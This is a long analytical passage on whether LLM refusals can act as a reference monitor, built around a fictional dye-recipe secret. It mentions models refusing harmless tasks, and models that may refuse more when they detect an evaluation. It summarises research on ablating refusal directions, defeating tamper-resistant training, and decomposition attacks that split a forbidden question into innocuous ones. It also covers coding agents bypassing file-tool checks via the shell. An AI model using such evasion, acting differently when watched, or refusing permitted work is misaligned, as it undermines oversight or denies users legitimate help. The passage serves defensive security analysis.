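If ordinary training can damage refusals by accident, someone who knows how the model produces them can presumably damage them more precisely. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) reported that refusal depended on one direction in the activations of each chat model it examined, meaning one pattern across the list of numbers that represents each token. Removing that pattern largely stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding more of it made them refuse harmless ones.

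Later work found more than one direction for refusal, but did not make refusal look much harder to remove. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) compared 11 sets of requests that a model might decline for different reasons, such as danger, missing information or inability to do the task. The directions for these sets were clearly distinct, but strengthening any of them had nearly the same effect on how often the model refused. The choice of direction mainly affected how the model phrased the refusal. Suppressing the safety direction removed most safety refusals but left some of the other kinds.

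Refusal behaviour is similarly concentrated in the weights. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) describes transplanting blocks of weights from models with safety training into matching models without it. Most of the refusal behaviour that transferred came from one type of component, and the same region in the middle of the network came first in all six searches. However, transplanting more blocks sometimes reduced refusals, so the blocks' effects were not simply additive.

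Anderson wanted the check to be small enough for people to analyse, and a compact mechanism helps with that. But a kernel is also in memory that ordinary programs cannot write to. Nothing separates the part of the model that produces refusals from the rest of the weights file, and Carl can write to all of it. He can also remove the refusals without removing the recipe, because training never made the recipe depend on them.

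### Training a model to resist tampering

Some researchers have tried to build the protection into the weights themselves. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, introduced a method called TAR, which simulates attacks during training. In simplified form, it searches for weights θ that minimise

λ₁ · (average of L_safe(attack(θ)) over simulated attacks) + λ₂ · L_keep(θ)

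Here attack(θ) stands for the weights after an attacker has fine-tuned them. L_safe is low if the safeguard still works after the attack, and L_keep is low if the unattacked model has kept its other abilities. The λs set the balance between the two.

The gain for refusals was modest. After five fine-tuning attacks, harmful requests succeeded 63.9% of the time on average, compared with 72.5% for the same model with ordinary refusal training. The model's conversation score fell from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10. A second version, meant to suppress hazardous knowledge rather than produce refusals, did much better in the original tests. After attack, it answered 35% of multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology correctly, compared with 70.5% for the unprotected model and 25% for guessing. Its accuracy on other subjects fell from 67% to 55%.

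These results have held up poorly in independent tests. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, re-examined the knowledge version of TAR and an earlier method, RepNoise. They repeated the original RepNoise evaluation five times, changing only the order of the attacker's training examples. In two of the settings, the worst of the five runs left the model almost as harmful as one with no defence. TAR also failed when they repeated its attacks with different random seeds. An attacker can run an attack several times and keep the best result, so an average or a single run can overstate how well a defence works.

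Qi and colleagues did not test TAR's refusal version because its reported benefit was marginal. They suggest developers make narrower claims, like the rating that the testing body Underwriters Laboratories has for safes that withstand an expert with common tools for 15 minutes.

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a later and broader comparison, tested 21 open-weight models against nine kinds of tampering. Five of the models were versions of one Llama model with added defences. The study scored harmful answers from 0 to 1 and counted an attack only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on a general ability test, since a model that has lost its abilities is not much use to an attacker. All 21 models had worst-case scores above 0.74. TAR lowered the worst-case score by 0.12, but before any attack, the protected model scored only 0.18 on the ability test, compared with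 about 0.45 for the unprotected one.

Hossain and colleagues then applied seven defences themselves to three models, and none withstood the full set of attacks while preserving the model's abilities. Some helped against a much weaker attack, in which training was brief and only 2% of the data was harmful. In that attack, a defence called Booster cut one model's harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07 after they tuned its settings. In the full-strength version, the score was at least 0.82 with every defence they tuned. In early tests, two larger models, with 32 and 70 billion weights, were about as easy to tamper with as the small ones.

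So tamper-resistant training may protect against a careless or limited attacker, but on current evidence it would not stop Carl if he were determined. Filtering restricted material out of the training data avoids relying on refusals, but *Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes even that as "not unbreakable" once people can modify the weights.

### What a closed service protects

The company should not let Carl have the weights, one could reply, and many commercial developers do keep theirs on their own servers and let customers send only text. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) notes that users of such closed models cannot reach the weights or the internal states, so attacks that modify either do not apply to these models. The protection comes from ordinary access control on a file, which is the kind of check Anderson had in mind. Keeping the weights private also lets the developer repair a model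 after discovering a weakness. *Security Stress Test*, a study of the open-weight model DeepSeek-V4-Pro by the research organisation FAR.AI, points out that nobody can do this for copies that people have already downloaded.

Offering the model only through a closed service is a good way to protect the weights, provided that customers cannot change them. Some developers sell fine-tuning as a service, which lets customers change a model's weights without seeing them, and Qi and colleagues report that refusal training does not reliably survive this. The operator's own staff can also weaken the refusals by accident, so somebody still has to test the model after retraining and control who may retrain it.

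Ben can still influence the check when the service is closed, because he writes part of the text from which the model computes its decision. The operator can make his task harder, since it controls the software around the model and can watch for repeated attempts. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimated what an attacker would have to spend on a reliable jailbreak, an input that gets a model to give what its safeguards should withhold. The cost varied more than a hundredfold across four leading models. For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the testers found no universal jailbreak, meaning one strategy that works on most forbidden questions in a domain, for less than an estimated $14,000. That is a substantial obstacle for someone like Ben, but Anthropic and OpenAI both use other safeguards alongside refusals, so the figure does not show how well the refusals would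 have worked on their own.

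## Whether every route to the knowledge passes through the check

Complete mediation requires a check on every access to a protected object, by every route. Operating systems can come close to this because there are few routes to a file. The kernel runs the same check when Ben's text editor, spreadsheet or email program tries to open the recipe, whether he wants to print it, translate it or count its words.

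A language model has no read operation for the recipe. It can produce "62 °C" in answer to a direct question or while doing some other task.

### One secret, many tasks

Ben might ask the company's model to summarise the dye laboratory's work, or to describe it in German for a customer. He might ask for a program that simulates the blue bath with realistic constants. He could write a recipe with the bath at 70 °C and ask the model to correct it, or ask for a hint about whether 70 is too hot. If the model can operate the laboratory's equipment, he could have it prepare a test bath and then read the temperature off the display himself, even if the model's written reply is only "Done."

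A policy that denies Ben the recipe covers all of these requests, but refusal training covers only a sample of them, and Yunis and colleagues showed that small models are unreliable at extending what they have learned to the rest. The developer can't guard a single internal store instead, because models can use different components to produce the same fact in different formats, as Elhelo and colleagues found.

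Some refusals protect no knowledge, which is further evidence that models learn to refuse kinds of request. Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, gave Llama-3.1-8B harmless tasks to perform on alarming text, such as judging the sentiment of a question about killing someone. The model refused some of them, although the sentiment of a question gives no information about how to kill. Inside the model, the wrongly refused requests were close to answered requests for the same task, and the activation pattern behind the wrongful refusals differed from task to task. These results come from one small model and concern wrongful refusals, so they are only indirect evidence about the opposite error, in which a model answers an unusual request it should have refused.

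Yuan and colleagues grade answers instead of requests. This should help because a leaked detail, such as a temperature, is equally unsafe in a translation or a program. It helps less when the model's output is an action, or when the answers are harmful only in combination.

### Checks in single tools

Coding agents read and write files and run commands on a programmer's computer, much as an operating system does for its users. In *Ring-0 by Default*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) searched these agents for counterparts to 116 mechanisms from operating-system textbooks. (Ring 0 is the processor mode with full privileges, which operating systems reserve for the kernel.) Only 11 had a counterpart that worked in essentially the same way. Another 65 were missing, most of them protections, and 26 existed in a weakened form, where the protection depended on the model following an instruction or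 on a check that another route bypassed.

They then ran 13 experiments on three products, Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, covering 25 of the mechanisms. The results matched the analysis for 16, refined it for seven and changed the verdict for two. In one experiment, Gemini CLI's file tool refused to write outside the project folder, even in the product's most permissive mode, but the agent could also run shell commands, which had no such check. In all five runs with a real model, the agent wrote the file through the shell, in four of them after the file tool had refused. A backup program that escapes the kernel's check would create the same flaw. Web access had a similar gap, since the built-in fetch tools of two products checked which machine they were contacting and shell commands did not.

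Li, Huang and colleagues also assessed whether common defences meet Anderson's three requirements. Rules written in the system prompt met none of them. The model may not follow a rule, so the rule doesn't govern every access. Text from a user or a web page enters the same input and can override the rule, and nobody can verify the rule's effect because it depends on a neural network. A sandbox, which confines the whole agent from outside, met all three requirements.

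Most of these verdicts are based on documentation and design, and only 25 are backed by experiments. The experiments used one model and specific product versions. They tested whether a boundary held but did not measure how often attacks succeed.

The study is also about actions. It treats the model as the agent's processor and leaves the model's own properties out of scope. An agent has to make a call to write a file, and outside software can intercept that call, so engineers can move the check from the individual tool to the whole process. The model makes no such call when it recalls 62 °C. Outside software can first intervene when the model outputs text or an action, and it must then recognise the temperature in whatever form it has taken.

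A rule about Process K in the system prompt has the same weaknesses as a rule about files, and a refusal learned for one kind of task resembles a check in a single tool. An engineer can put a sandbox around files, but there is no known equivalent for the recipe inside the weights.

### Permitted answers that add up

Even a check that classified every answer correctly could fail if Ben combined the answers. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) calls this a mosaic prompt. In the paper's notation, a forbidden text w equals S(e₁, e₂, …, eₙ), where each e is a permitted piece and S is the structure that joins them. For example, someone could request the functions of a piece of ransomware in separate conversations, when each function also has ordinary uses. The check evaluates one piece at a time and never receives S, which may exist only in the user's head.

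The pieces have to contain something the user lacks. A model that can print every letter of the alphabet has not leaked every secret, because only someone who already knew a secret could put its letters in order. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues accept that the practical risk varies by case.

Process K is an easy case. Suppose Ben has learned enough about the trade to narrow each of the five settings to eight equally likely values. That leaves 8⁵ = 32,768 possible recipes, and identifying the right one takes log₂ 32,768 = 15 bits, or 3 bits per setting. Five answers worth 3 bits each would give him the full recipe.

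A follow-up, Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, offers a way to measure this. Let p₀ be the probability that an attacker gives to the correct answer to a forbidden question before talking to the model, and p₁ the probability afterwards. The leakage is

leakage = p₁ · log₂(p₁ / p₀)

The logarithm measures how much the attacker has learned. The factor p₁ is there because going from 0.1% to 0.9% confidence is less dangerous than going from 10% to 90%, although both are ninefold increases.

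Here are five questions that a purchasing clerk, a plumber or a scheduler might ask about the blue bath. Ben asks each one in a new conversation. The last column applies the formula to the whole recipe, starting from p₀ = 1/32,768.

| Question | Answer | Recipes still possible | Total leakage so far (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| How hot do the pipes from the bath get? | 62 °C, the same as the bath | 4,096 | 0.0007 |
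| How acidic is the water we drain from it? | pH 4.3, the same as the bath | 512 | 0.01 |
| How much salt does a 1,000-litre batch need? | 18 kg | 64 | 0.14 |
| How long does each batch stay in the bath? | 47 minutes | 8 | 1.5 |
| How long does a batch take to cool by 30 °C? | 20 minutes | 1 | 15 |

Each answer carries 3 bits, but by this measure the first three leak almost nothing about the recipe and the fifth leaks nearly all of it. The fifth question contains no sign that four others came before it.

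A defence therefore has to assume that the person asking may already know the rest. Glukhov, Han and colleagues define a limit ε on the expected leakage from any single answer, whatever the attacker knew beforehand (within a chosen range). If the answers give away nothing extra through their connections with one another, k answers leak at most kε. One way to enforce the limit is to give the real answer with probability t and an empty reply otherwise, where

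t = ε / (the most that any single answer could leak)

If the company will tolerate an expected leakage of 1 bit over five questions, ε is 0.2. One answer can leak 3 bits to someone who knows the other four settings, so t is 0.2/3, or one in 15. The purchasing clerk who needs to order salt would also get an answer only one time in 15. Asking again would use up more of the limit. Glukhov, Han and colleagues prove a more general bound for any mechanism that keeps to ε. Roughly, an honest user can learn much more than ε only if they want to know something different from what the attacker wants.

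Another test of the attack used multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology and chemistry. A small model broke each forbidden question into innocuous ones, sent them to a larger model behind a safety filter and used the replies to choose an answer. In biology, this leaked about twice as much information as an automated jailbreak (0.95 against 0.43 with one small model, and 0.59 against 0.28 with another), and it set off the filter less often.

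More capable models can still contribute to a task whose overall aim they don't know. In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) tested a weaker model, gpt-oss-120b, on a set of difficult cybersecurity exercises. It solved none of them with a standard agent set-up, but solved 37% to 40% when it gave narrow subtasks to GPT-5.2 agents that were unaware of the larger task. In a 2025 case that Anthropic disclosed, attackers similarly divided an operation against about thirty targets into small tasks that looked defensive. Anthropic identified the operation by combining evidence from separate sessions.

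### The same problem in statistical databases

Database researchers met this problem in the 1970s. A census office, for example, wants to publish totals and averages without revealing any individual's record. *Secure Databases* (Dobkin, Jones and Lipton, 1979) describes a database of nine political donors that released only group totals, such as the sum given by the steel industry or by Republicans. Anyone who collected the 12 available totals could work out what each donor had given.

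They contrasted this with file protection. An operating system can break a complex operation into accesses to single objects and check each one separately, but a database has to account for what it has already disclosed to the user. A conventional kernel would handle this problem no better than the model. If the company kept the five settings in five files and gave Ben permission to read each one, the kernel would correctly approve all five requests, and Ben would have the recipe. Anderson's requirements ensure that the policy governs every access, but the policy has to forbid dangerous combinations.

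Databases have three partial remedies. The first is to keep a query history and refuse any new query that overlaps too much with earlier ones. Denning (1980), in *Secure Statistical Databases with Random Sample Queries*, knew of no efficient way to do this, since the system might have to compare each query with every previous one. People could also get around the restriction with many queries that each overlapped only slightly.

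A budget limits the number of queries. Dobkin and colleagues proved that if every query sums exactly k records, no two queries share more than r of them, and the user already knows l records, then uncovering a new one takes at least

1 + (k − (l + 1)) / r

queries. With k = 10, r = 1 and l = 0, the minimum is 10, so a budget of nine is safe. If queries may share nine records, the guaranteed minimum falls to two. It also falls as the user's prior knowledge grows, and *The future of statistical disclosure control* (2018) points out that colluding users can get around a limit altogether.

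The third remedy is to add random noise to the answers. If each answer gets new noise, a user can repeat the query and average out the noise. Fixing the noise for each query prevents this, but the user can then reword the query, and Denning noted that recognising all equivalent wordings is computationally intractable. The amount of noise also has to grow with the number of queries. *An operational architecture for privacy-by-design in public service applications* (2020) recounts Dinur and Nissim's result that a user can reconstruct almost all of a database with n rows from somewhat more than n random queries, unless each answer's error is at least on the order of √n. Differential privacy, the modern form of this remedy, sets the noise so that adding or removing one person's record barely changes the probability of any answer.

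To keep a history for Process K, the company would need a log of everything the model had told each person and a way to recognise that "18 kg for 1,000 litres" discloses the salt setting. To enforce a budget, it would also need to estimate how many bits each answer revealed. A 9-bit budget would stop Ben with 64 possible recipes left, but it would also stop an honest supervisor who needed a fourth figure to plan the week's work.

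Adding noise fits this problem worst. It works for a census because the honest analyst wants a total and the snoop wants one person's record, so a random error can hide the record without spoiling the total. Here the purchasing clerk and Ben want the same number, so noise that hides it from Ben would also make the clerk order the wrong amount of salt.

The model can't apply any of these remedies by itself. Its weights stay the same from one conversation to the next, and its context normally holds only the current conversation. When Ben asks his fifth question, the model has no record of the first four and can't tell how many more are coming. The operator can store past conversations and put them into the context, but then the memory comes from software outside the model, which also has to identify which conversations belong to Ben.

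### Monitors that remember

Brown and colleagues built a monitor of this kind. It scores how suspicious each request is and groups similar requests from all accounts. When a group accumulates enough evidence, the monitor sends examples to a language model that judges them together. With ten times as many benign conversations as harmful ones, it caught 81% to 87% of the distributed attacks and wrongly refused something in 2.4% to 3.1% of benign conversations. A monitor that looked at one conversation at a time caught 75% at a similar error rate. With a hundred times as many benign conversations, the first monitor caught 66% and the second 55%. Memory across conversations helped, but the monitor still missed many attacks, and a large public service might have a far higher proportion of benign traffic.

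Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, explain why better analysis of the requests may not close the gap. They imagine an ideal monitor that receives every request and has exact information about what each answer would provide. Five accounts ask the five questions about the blue bath. The accounts could belong to five employees who each use their own answer, or Ben could control all five. The requests are identical in both cases, so the monitor has to treat them identically.

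It can still stop Ben by blocking just one of the five questions, and it does the least harm by choosing the one that honest employees ask least. Suppose ten of them ask about the pipes for each time that Ben does. If the monitor can't tell Ben's request from theirs and he gets one attempt, the lowest success rate it can hold him to is

1 − B / D

where D is 10 and B is the number of honest requests it blocks on average. To halve Ben's chances, it has to turn away five honest employees.

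Sun and colleagues tested practical monitors on 91 programming tasks and 11,393 innocent requests for the same pieces of code. They allowed each monitor to refuse at most 1% of those innocent requests and 0.5% of unrelated ones. On unfamiliar kinds of task, when innocent requests were plentiful, every monitor that stayed within these limits let through at least 99% of attacks on the first attempt and all of them by the second. The tasks were synthetic, and nobody knows how often real users pool answers across accounts, so these figures don't estimate how common such attacks are.

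The monitor does better when it can recognise honest users. If they keep stable accounts and the attacker arrives with a new one, the ideal monitor can stop nearly all single-attempt attacks by refusing about 0.8% of the innocent requests for the same code, compared with 17.5% if everyone has a new account. Retries reduce this advantage, partly because the attacker learns from each refusal what to change. The dye company is better placed than a public service because Ben has one login and cannot create more, though he could still ask four colleagues to put one question each.

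## Whether the check can be verified

Anderson's third requirement was that people could analyse the check completely. The strictest way to meet it is formal verification, in which engineers write down exactly what a program should do and then prove, with a computer checking each step, that the code does this for every possible input.

### What a proof about a kernel covers

The best-known verified kernel is seL4, which handles only essentials such as memory, scheduling and messages between programs. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009), in *seL4*, proved that its 8,700 lines of C always behave as a specification requires. They used three descriptions of the kernel. The abstract specification describes what each system call (a program's request to the kernel) does, but not how. The executable specification adds the data structures and algorithms, and the third description is the C code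 that runs. One proof connects the abstract specification to the executable one, and another connects the executable specification to the C code, so the code cannot do anything that the abstract specification rules out.

Much of the work went into more than 150 invariants, which are facts that must hold before and after every system call, such as that objects in kernel memory never overlap. The proof was 200,000 lines long and took about 20 person-years, of which 11 went into seL4 itself and about 9 into languages and tools that other projects could reuse.

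If Ben used a computer running seL4, he could send the kernel malformed or malicious system calls, and the proof would cover those as well as ordinary ones. Testing gives much weaker assurance. Student projects and an adaptation to other hardware had found 16 defects in the C code before its verification began in earnest, and verification found another 144. Most were simple mistakes such as typos, but many could have crashed the kernel or created a security hole.

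The 2009 proof assumed that the compiler, the hardware and a few parts of the kernel, such as its assembly code, were correct. Klein, Andronick and colleagues later proved that the compiled program matches the C code and that the kernel enforces access control correctly (*Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*). No proof can show that the specification is what people wanted. If an administrator puts Ben on the recipe's access list by mistake, a verified kernel will follow the list and give him the file.

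### Proofs written by machines

Few projects can spend 20 person-years on a proof, but language models have greatly reduced the work involved. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with Theorem, a formal-methods company, in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The proofs run to 180 million lines, according to *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026).

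The libraries already had fuzz tests, which feed a program many generated inputs to see whether any crash it. Anthropic and Theorem turned these tests into statements about every input. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points*, the proofs show that the test programs exit normally, without a crash or memory error, on any input under 64 MB. There are more than 2^500,000,000 such inputs, so fuzzing could never try them all. The work took a few weeks. The guarantee applies to a model of one type of processor running Linux, and the libraries may still have other bugs.

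*Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2026) describes how AI agents were used to verify xv6, a complete kernel with 6,657 lines of code, whose developers did not write it with verification in mind. The project took 102 days, including building the proof framework, and uncovered 11 bugs in the kernel. A proof checker validated the 1.6 million lines of proof, so Kaashoek and Zeldovich didn't have to read them. But they did have to plan the proof and help design the intermediate specifications, and their prompts to the agents were about three times as long as their paper.

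They also had to decide what to prove. Their theorem implies that no user program can corrupt the kernel's memory, but it does not cover noninterference, the property that what a user sees does not depend on data they aren't allowed to read. On this verified kernel, Ben could not overwrite the code that checks his permissions, but the theorem doesn't rule out Ana's data leaking to him in some other way.

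Tolmach and Klaus (*The proof is in the spec*, 2026) argue that as proofs become easier to produce, specification and modelling become the bottleneck. They work for a company that sells verification, so they have a commercial interest in the claim, but the xv6 project supports it. The specification is also the main obstacle to verifying a model's refusals.

### Why refusals have no specification

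A simplified version of the property the company wants from its kernel is:

for every user s and file f, if s receives any of the contents of f, then s is on the access list of f

Users, files and access lists all have exact representations in the computer's memory, so a proof can refer to them. For the model, the corresponding property might be:

for every user s and every text x that s can write, if the answer to x conveys Process K, then s has clearance for Process K

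The difficulty is defining "conveys". The company could define it as containing the string "62 °C", but then the model could tell Ben "143.6 °F" or "two degrees above sixty" without breaking the rule. That definition would also forbid a harmless answer about washing a tablecloth at 62 °C.

The leakage formula of Glukhov and colleagues is a better definition because it measures how much an answer increases someone's confidence in the secret. But it depends on what that person knew beforehand, which nobody can write down in full. A company could instead define a leak as whatever a second model labels a leak. A proof would then show only that the first model agrees with the second, whose judgement also has no specification.

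Hazardous expertise is even harder to define formally. OpenAI's test is whether an answer materially lowers the barrier to harm, which depends on the reader's skills and equipment as well as on the text. People can apply such a standard case by case and often agree, but a proof checker needs a definition that settles every case.

Even with a perfect definition, the proof would be very hard. With ordinary sampling, it would have to show that leaks are extremely rare rather than impossible. Klein and colleagues could also divide their proof along the boundaries between functions in the code, proving what each function requires and guarantees. A trained model has billions of weights and no such boundaries between the recipe, the refusals and everything else.

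Proofs that take less effort can still help with the software around the model, such as code that stops an answer when a refusal token appears. An engineer could prove that the user never receives any text after that token, but not that the model produces the token whenever it should.

Li and colleagues make a similar distinction in their audit of defences for coding agents. They judged that training a model to rank some instructions above others is neither tamperproof nor verifiable. They found that formal policy engines outside the model met all three of Anderson's requirements, but they gave external monitors whose correctness depends on a model only partial credit for verifiability.

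### What testing can establish

Without a proof, the company has to rely on tests. Suppose it sends the model 10,000 forbidden requests, drawn independently from the kinds it expects, and the model refuses them all. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^10,000. Setting that to 5% gives the largest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with the test:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/10,000) ≈ 3/10,000

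The failure rate of 3 in 10,000 is the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval. The true rate could be much lower, or even zero, but the test can't show that. If a large public service received a million such requests a day, a rate at this limit would mean about 300 failures a day. At the same rate, an attacker who made 10,000 independent attempts would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

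The limit also assumes that someone recognises every failure. If the grader overlooks one leak in ten, it rises to about 3.3 in 10,000.

A more serious problem is that Ben chooses his own wording. Suppose the tests use 100 wordings equally often. One produces the recipe once in 100 attempts, and the other 99 each produce it once in a million. The average failure rate is about 1 in 10,000, so the model has a 36% chance of passing all 10,000 trials. Someone who picked wordings at random would need about 30,000 attempts for a 95% chance of getting the recipe, but Ben would need only about 300 if he found the most effective wording.

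An attacker may also find a wording unlike any in the test, and then the test's limit on the failure rate does not apply. The difference in failure rate can be enormous, as the attacks on Kimi K3.1 Pro showed. Developers therefore also hire people to attack their models. Hours of failed attempts by these testers are evidence that a model is hard to break, but they don't give a limit on the failure rate for someone who tries a different approach.

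Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, found a way to learn more from a small test. They measured each query's elicitation probability, which is the probability that the model responds to it with the unwanted behaviour. The bad wording in the example has an elicitation probability of 1%, which a tester can estimate by sampling many answers to it, even if the first answer is a refusal. If n queries have elicitation probabilities p₁ to pₙ and each gets one answer, the chance of at least one failure is

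1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

A large deployment will include some queries that are riskier than any in the test. To estimate how risky, Jones and colleagues convert each probability p into a score, −log(−log p). Among the riskiest queries, the logarithm of the share that exceeds a given score falls roughly linearly with the score. They fit a line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to larger numbers of queries.

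They tested this on requests for help with dangerous chemical and biological substances, mostly using the probability of a particular harmful sentence or keyword as a stand-in for useful help. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk across 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. That is accurate enough to warn a developer about a problem the test did not reveal, but far from a guarantee. The method underestimated the risk of the single riskiest query 34% of the time.

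The method also assumes that the test queries come from the same source as the queries the model gets in use, and that attackers don't adapt to the model's answers. Ben would break both assumptions by reading a refusal and changing his next question.

The model may also behave differently in a test. Some models write in their reasoning that a request looks like an evaluation. If a model refuses more readily when it detects one, its failure rate will be lower in the test than in ordinary use. Running more trials of the same kind would narrow the confidence interval but not correct this bias.

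### Other sources of assurance

Certified robustness gives a real but narrow guarantee. In a method called erase-and-check, a filter examines the user's message in full, then with the last token removed, the last two removed, and so on up to a limit d. The system blocks the message if the filter flags any version. Suppose the filter flags Ben's plain question about Process K. If he adds up to d tokens to the end to disguise it, one of the shortened versions will be the original question, so the system will block his message.

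With d = 20, this takes 21 runs of the filter and protects against an addition of about one sentence, which is shorter than the inputs Wolf and colleagues needed. If Ben can insert tokens anywhere, the filter has to check every way of removing them. A message of 100 tokens has 166,751 versions to check if he may have inserted up to three tokens, and more than 10^20 if he may have inserted up to 20.

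Each extra check also adds a chance of blocking a harmless message. If the filter wrongly flags 1% of the texts it examines, 21 checks could block up to 21% of harmless messages. The certificate covers only questions that the filter would have flagged in their original form, so its coverage depends on ordinary testing of the filter. Ben can avoid the certificate's coverage entirely by rewording his question or splitting it across conversations.

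Interpretability research might eventually allow something closer to Anderson's complete analysis by showing what makes the model refuse. Current findings are better at revealing problems than at ruling them out. Cao and colleagues' probes still worked on a model that had almost stopped refusing, so a working probe would not prove that the company's own model would refuse.

The same experiments suggest that each time Carl retrains the company's model, he could measure the gap between harmful and harmless requests just before the answer begins, and treat a shrinking gap as an early warning alongside ordinary tests. Even if the gap did not shrink, the model might still reveal the recipe another way, since models can reach the same fact by several routes. To verify the refusals, someone would have to find every such route.

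A safety case combines several kinds of evidence into a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It divides the main claim into smaller ones and gives the evidence and assumptions behind each. Safety cases are common in fields such as nuclear power and aviation.

The dye company might want to claim that Ben has less than a 1% chance of getting Process K from the model in a year. If he can try 20 times on each of 250 working days, he has 5,000 attempts. At a failure rate of 3 in 10,000, his chance of at least one success is 78%. To support the claim with tests alone, the company would have to show a failure rate of at most 2 in a million, which would take about 1.5 million trials without a failure.

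The company could instead add software that locks an account after ten refusals until someone has reviewed it. Ben's chance of success before the first review would then be about 0.3%. The counter is a small piece of ordinary code, so an engineer could verify it. But the calculation assumes that the check fails on Ben's wording as often as it did in the company's tests, and it may fail much more often. Writing out the argument makes this assumption easy to find and challenge.

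### Whether the standard is too strict

One objection is that hardly any software in daily use meets Anderson's standard. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* reports that Claude Mythos Preview identified 23,019 possible vulnerabilities in 281 open-source projects. Outside security firms reviewed 1,900 of them and confirmed 1,726. Companies keep valuable secrets on systems with flaws like these, and they manage the risk by fixing bugs, watching for intruders and limiting who can log in. A refusal that makes a secret hard to extract will likewise stop many people who would otherwise have taken it. By this argument, it is unfair to require a proof for a language model when the operating system it runs on has none.

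The objection is sound for many uses, but repairs are less dependable in a model than in a kernel. A programmer who finds a bug in a kernel can correct the faulty lines. Klein and colleagues found that re-proving seL4 correct after small local changes took little work, roughly in proportion to the size of the change. A developer who finds a bad refusal usually has to train the model further, which can change its answers to other requests, so the earlier test results may no longer apply.

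How much this matters depends on how much harm one failure can do. Suppose the public service uses refusals to keep its model from writing customers' school essays. Three hundred failures a day would do it very little harm, and refusal training would be a good safeguard. If the same model held Process K, the first failure could be enough to end its secrecy.

An attacker's costs also have to be compared with the potential gain. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak costing less than $14,000 for two leading models. That cost might deter a curious employee, but it would be small for a competitor to whom Process K was worth $2 million.

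A single successful attempt to obtain dangerous biological knowledge could contribute to many deaths, and the people at risk have no say in how much failure the developer accepts. For a service with a million relevant requests a day, testers would need to run about 1.1 billion trials without a failure to bring the upper limit on expected failures down to one a year. Even then, the limit would hold only if attackers worded their requests as the testers did.

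## How the system knows who is asking

The dye company's policy allows Ana to see Process K but not Ben, so applying it requires knowing which of them is asking. Anderson left identifying the user to the login system. Without a verified name in its context, a refusal-trained model has to infer from what someone typed who they are and what they want.

### The same words from Ana and Ben

Suppose Ana is allowed to know about Process K and Ben is not, and each opens a new conversation and types "What bath temperature does Process K use?" If the model answers this text with probability q, it wrongly refuses Ana with probability 1 − q and wrongly answers Ben with probability q. These error rates add up to 1 for any q, so more training can't reduce their total.

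The company can still choose the less costly error. Let w be the share of people sending these words who have clearance, and suppose a leak costs c times as much as a wrongful refusal. The average cost per request is

w(1 − q) + (1 − w)cq

This is lowest at q = 0 if c is greater than w / (1 − w), and at q = 1 if c is smaller. If nine in ten of the people asking have clearance, the company should refuse everyone if a leak is more than nine times as bad as a wrongful refusal. Leaking a valuable recipe almost certainly is that bad, so Ana can't use the model for her own work.

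Ana could add that she works in the dye laboratory, but Ben can type the same sentence. Models respond to this kind of framing. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request to collect credentials from a company's cloud storage and erase the logs. Three leading models refused it with one introduction and complied with another, although the requested actions were identical.

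When someone asks for hazardous expertise, the system often doesn't know their purpose. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) notes that making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against, and that the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic components of snake venom. Someone planning harm can describe their work in the same terms as a vaccine researcher would.

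### Checking the person as well as the question

A provider could learn who is asking from somewhere other than the conversation. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) proposes a framework for doing so. The provider and experts in each field first divide sensitive knowledge into content categories by topic and risk. In the paper's example from pathogen biology, basic knowledge is low risk, protocols for the gene-editing tool CRISPR are moderate risk, and details of viral surface proteins are high risk.

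The provider then decides what users must prove to access each category. Basic knowledge is open to everyone, the CRISPR protocols require an identity check, and the surface proteins require a biosafety certificate. An identity check costs less than $2 per user. It mainly deters misuse and leaves a trail for investigators. A certificate is stronger evidence because an authority has already judged that its holder can handle dangerous material responsibly.

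When the model writes an answer, a classifier assigns it to a category and ordinary software looks up the user's account. In outline:

```
category = classify(answer)
if category is open, or the account has passed the check for it:
    send the answer
else if the classifier is confident:
    withhold the answer and say which check the user needs
else:
    log the request and review the answer before sending it
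```

This is a fail-safe default for everything in a restricted category. It also makes a forbidden question harder to split into innocent ones, because the user needs a credential for the pieces too. The dye company could put each of Process K's five settings in its own category, with the salt open to the purchasing clerk and the temperature open to the plumber. Ben has neither job, so he would get no answer to any of his five questions from his own account.

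Wybitul estimates that even a crude rule requiring verification for every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85% of requests. The figure comes from a million anonymised conversations with Claude, grouped by topic. Wybitul added up the topics whose descriptions contained terms such as "virus", "genom" or "immune", after excluding some false matches such as agriculture. For comparison, one set of safety classifiers wrongly refused about 0.5% of requests.

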